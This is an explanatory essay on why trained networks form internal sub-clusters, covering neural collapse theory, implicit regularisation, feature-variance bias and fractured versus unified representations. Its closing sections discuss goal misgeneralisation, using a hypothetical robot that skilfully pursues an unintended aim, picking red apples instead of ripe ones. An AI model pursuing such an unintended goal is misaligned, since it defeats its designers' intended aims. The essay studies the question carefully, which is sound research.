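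This addresses a gap in the unconstrained features model, which has no earlier layers and so can't be used to calculate the weight penalty for removing colour in them. In the networks that Súkeník and colleagues study, each block of layers adds a correction to its input. Suppose moving a representation by a distance of 1 in a single block takes a weight of 1, with a squared penalty of 1. Dividing the move equally among 100 blocks takes a weight of 0.01 in each, for a total penalty of 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01. A deep enough network can therefore remove colour with almost no penalty.

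Removing colour from the representation can also reduce the weight penalty. These networks rescale every representation to the same length before the readout, so a larger colour component leaves a smaller class component. An apple at (3, 1) has a length of about 3.16. Moving it to (3.16, 0) would let a readout weight of 0.95 give the same score of 3 that a weight of 1 gave before, and the penalty on that weight would fall by 10%.

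The theorem is hard to dispute as a statement about the best solution, but it is much weaker as an account of trained networks, because it does not show that gradient descent reaches that solution or how long it would take. In the merged CIFAR-10 experiment, airplanes and dogs were still separate after 1,000 epochs. They might have merged eventually, but this explanation is difficult to test because one can always say that the network needed more training.

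Depth is another problem, because the ResNet-18 in that experiment has only eight blocks. Each block has two layers of weights, and for blocks of that kind the theorem requires a weight penalty that vanishes as the network gets deeper, whereas ordinary training keeps weight decay fixed. Even near the best solution, the remaining variation could form two compact sub-clusters. The theorem also covers only training examples.

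### Do the data, architecture and optimiser decide?

Another view is that the stated objective allows more than one representation, and the rest of the training process determines which one the network learns. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Learning the identity* with a network of two linear layers, trained to reproduce its input with random noise added to the targets. In one dimension, the network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, so all pairs with w₁w₂ = 1, such as (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (-1, -1), have the same loss.

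Training quickly reached one of these solutions but did not stop there. It drifted along the curve of equally good pairs until it arrived at (1, 1) or (-1, -1), depending on where it started. The reason is that practical training takes steps of finite size, based on a few examples at a time. To a good approximation, it behaves as if it were minimising

loss + (η/4) × the average squared length of the gradient in one step

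where η is the learning rate. Nobody chose the second term. When each step uses one example, the average squared length is 4(w₁² + w₂²) on the curve, which is 8 for (1, 1) and 17 for (2, 0.5).

With more dimensions, the noise in the targets shaped the layers. If the noise in one coordinate had 16 times the variance of the noise in another, the first layer stretched the noisier coordinate twice as much (the fourth root of 16), and the second layer undid the stretching. Weight decay reduced this effect but did not remove it at any finite strength. With weight decay, training came close to the simplest solution, in which each layer passes its input on unchanged, only when all the coordinates were equally noisy. When Arditi and colleagues wrote each layer's trainable weights as a product of two matrices, the network could still compute the same set of functions, but training led to the simplest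 solution even without weight decay.

These small linear networks have invertible layers, so they could never merge two subclasses. They show that noise and notation can determine which internal structure a network learns when several give equal loss, but they don't show that either produces sub-clusters. The BREEDS experiment with shuffled classes is still the best evidence that the data affect sub-clusters.

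#### Features that the labels do require

The objective doesn't even determine how strongly a network represents the things it must learn. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network to answer two yes-or-no questions about a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy question was whether a particular entry was one, and the hard question was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The network learned to answer both perfectly on new lists, and both answers were linear readouts from the penultimate layer.

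Yet the easy answer explained over half of the variance in that layer, and the hard one only about 5%. A plot of the two directions of greatest variance showed two separate clusters, one for each value of the easy answer, and almost no trace of the hard one. By adding or subtracting the typical difference between "yes" and "no" representations, the researchers could flip either answer without changing the other. Flipping the hard answer took a much smaller shift, so the size of a difference between representations is a poor guide to its importance.

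Learning the hard answer first reduced the imbalance. Features that were rarer in the data accounted for less variance, even though the network learned them just as well. In one experiment with pictures of objects, networks with residual connections represented shape most strongly, while those without them represented colour most strongly. This difference disappeared when the task changed.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that such imbalances generally persist under weight decay and with different methods of updating the weights. In the 2024 experiments, however, combining dropout with Adam, a popular update method, slightly favoured the hard answer by the end of training.

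Lampinen and colleagues point out that the imbalance between easy and hard features misleads researchers whether or not it is called a "bias", because common methods treat variance as a sign of importance. They have some sympathy with the objection that "bias" is the wrong word, since easy and hard features involve different computations.

#### Why do separately trained networks often agree?

Separately trained networks often have similar representations, even though the objective leaves much of what they learn undetermined. Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations. The networks may share mainly the easiest features, which dominate any comparison. Or training may favour certain solutions for reasons common to many networks.

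Some evidence suggests that training constrains different networks in similar ways. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) shows that, for one family of mostly linear networks, the hidden gradient penalty leads to the same representation, up to rotation and scaling, even when the architectures and forms of input differ. In simulations by Nielsen and colleagues, wider networks also learned more similar representations. The training process may therefore determine a representation quite precisely even if the label loss doesn't.

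The data, architecture and optimiser seem to narrow down what a network learns a great deal, but they don't always fully determine it. The clusters that Nguyen and Kornblith found in natural classes depended partly on the random initialisation.

### Does it matter if the behaviour is right?

The strongest argument for ignoring a network's internal representations is that if two networks give the same answer to every possible input, and nobody changes either of them, a user has no reason to prefer one. The argument is correct under those conditions, but whether it applies in practice depends largely on how realistic they are.

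*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks whose full behaviour is visible. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so one picture shows the network's response to every pixel. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network with the same layers, starting from new random weights, to draw the same skull, and the two pictures look identical.

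The networks are very different internally. In the Picbreeder network, a symmetrical pattern appears in early layers, and some neurons correspond to features such as the eyes or mouth. The conventionally trained network contains an irregular patchwork, with no clear symmetry before the output. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, whereas changing a weight in the other network distorts the picture haphazardly.

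Kumar and colleagues call the tidy organisation a "unified factored representation" and the untidy one a "fractured entangled representation". *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the same contrast in terms of tests, where intervening inside the networks reveals a difference that observing only their outputs does not.

The second network still looked disordered when the researchers viewed its neurons in other combinations, and when they changed many weights at once in random directions. They had to check other combinations because the matrix A can scramble any layer without affecting the output, so the network might have looked tidy in a suitable one. A more serious limitation is that the detailed comparison covers only three pictures. The Picbreeder networks also evolved through many human choices, so they provide little evidence about what conventional training on a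 different task would produce.

#### When somebody changes the network

Hidden differences between networks can matter once training resumes. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this with networks that computed the absolute value of x, a V-shaped function. They built some by hand so that one weight controlled the slope on both sides, and trained others in the usual way. They then trained each network on positive inputs only, first towards a different slope and then back to the original, repeating this cycle many times. Afterwards, they checked whether the networks still gave the right answers for negative inputs.

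The hand-built networks forgot substantially less. Changing their shared weight moved both sides of the V together and then brought both back. In the ordinary networks, changes that fitted the positive side disturbed the negative side. Picbreeder networks showed a similar advantage, and training new networks to copy the tidy representations also reduced forgetting. However, too large a change of slope broke the hand-built structure as well.

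The test may measure entanglement more than unity. A network with two separate slopes, one for each side, would also pass, because training on positive inputs would not change the negative side. The tidy networks were also either designed by hand or bred by people, and Lehman and Stanley both took part in the earlier skull study. But the result does show that networks with the same outputs now can produce different outputs after further training.

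If a particular kind of representation is valuable, researchers can try to include it in the training objective. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes adding a learned loss that rewards regular patterns in the hidden layers.

The assumption that networks agree on every input is also unrealistic, because nobody can check every photograph that an image classifier might receive. If networks agree only on a test set, hidden differences may be early evidence that they will behave differently on other inputs, as may be the case for the networks that differed on pixelated images. The differences may also be harmless, and finding out requires new test inputs or an intervention.

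### From unrequested distinctions to unrequested goals

The classifier separated red and green apples into sub-clusters, although nobody trained it to. This might seem to support a worry about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. Perhaps a more capable system could acquire unintended goals in the same way.

The evidence supports the premise that a loss leaves much of a network's internal organisation undetermined, but not the inference from learned distinctions to learned goals. In the simplest case, the readout ignores the difference between red and green apples, so the difference doesn't affect any output. Something with no effect on what a system does can't be a goal it pursues. The reparametrisation argument is the most rigorous support for the premise, but it works only because the network's behaviour stays exactly the same.

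Goal misgeneralisation is a closer comparison. It occurs when a system remains capable in new situations but pursues an unintended aim, because that aim coincided with the intended one during training. Suppose designers train a robot to pick ripe apples in an orchard where all and only the ripe apples are red. In a new orchard, where some unripe apples are red and some ripe ones are green, it might skilfully pick the unripe red apples and leave the ripe green ones. Either aim would have earned the same rewards in training.

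That is a problem of behaviour on new inputs, so it is more like underspecification than sub-clusters. The networks studied by D'Amour and colleagues behaved differently after equally successful training. But a classifier that fails on pixelated photographs is not pursuing a goal. Evidence of a goal would have to show the robot choosing different actions in different situations to reach the same result, such as going round a fence or moving a ladder to get at red apples.

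The robot would need to separate red from green to pursue such a goal, but it would also need to do so for the harmless aim of sorting apples by colour. Finding this separation is therefore little evidence of which aim, if any, the robot has. A distinction that has no effect now could acquire one later, as happened when unequal numbers of red and green apples gave colour a weight in the readout. This is a reason to repeat tests after further training, but a later effect would not be evidence that the robot had the goal all along.

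#### What better evidence would look like

To connect a sub-cluster with a goal, researchers would first have to show that the distinction affects behaviour. They could shift the robot's representation of a green apple towards red and see whether the robot reaches for the apple. If it does, colour affects its actions. They would then repeat the test in orchards with different layouts and obstacles to see whether the changed actions still lead to the same result.

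Changing activations only in the layer with the clearest clusters may underestimate how much a distinction between categories affects a model's output. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) studied how a language model represents numbers on either side of a change in the number of digits, such as 9 and 10. Shifting activations along the category direction in layers 5 and 8 changed the model's confidence by up to 0.621. In layers 16 to 27, where the categories were most distinct, the effect was only 0.01 to 0.06.

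The lack of a visible cluster would not show that a network has no unintended structure either. In the experiment with easy and hard answers, the plot of the main directions missed a feature that fully controlled one of the network's two outputs. In principle, features could be much harder to detect. Lampinen and colleagues point to homomorphic encryption, which computes with encrypted data without decrypting them, so that even the intermediate results look meaningless to anyone without the key. This technique is too slow for many practical uses, so ordinary networks are unlikely to resemble it.

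Researchers can use interventions to test only the features they have already thought of or found. A strong intervention on one feature can also hide the effect of another. If shifting colour always changes which apple the robot picks, the robot may also be responding to size, but the experiment would not reveal it.
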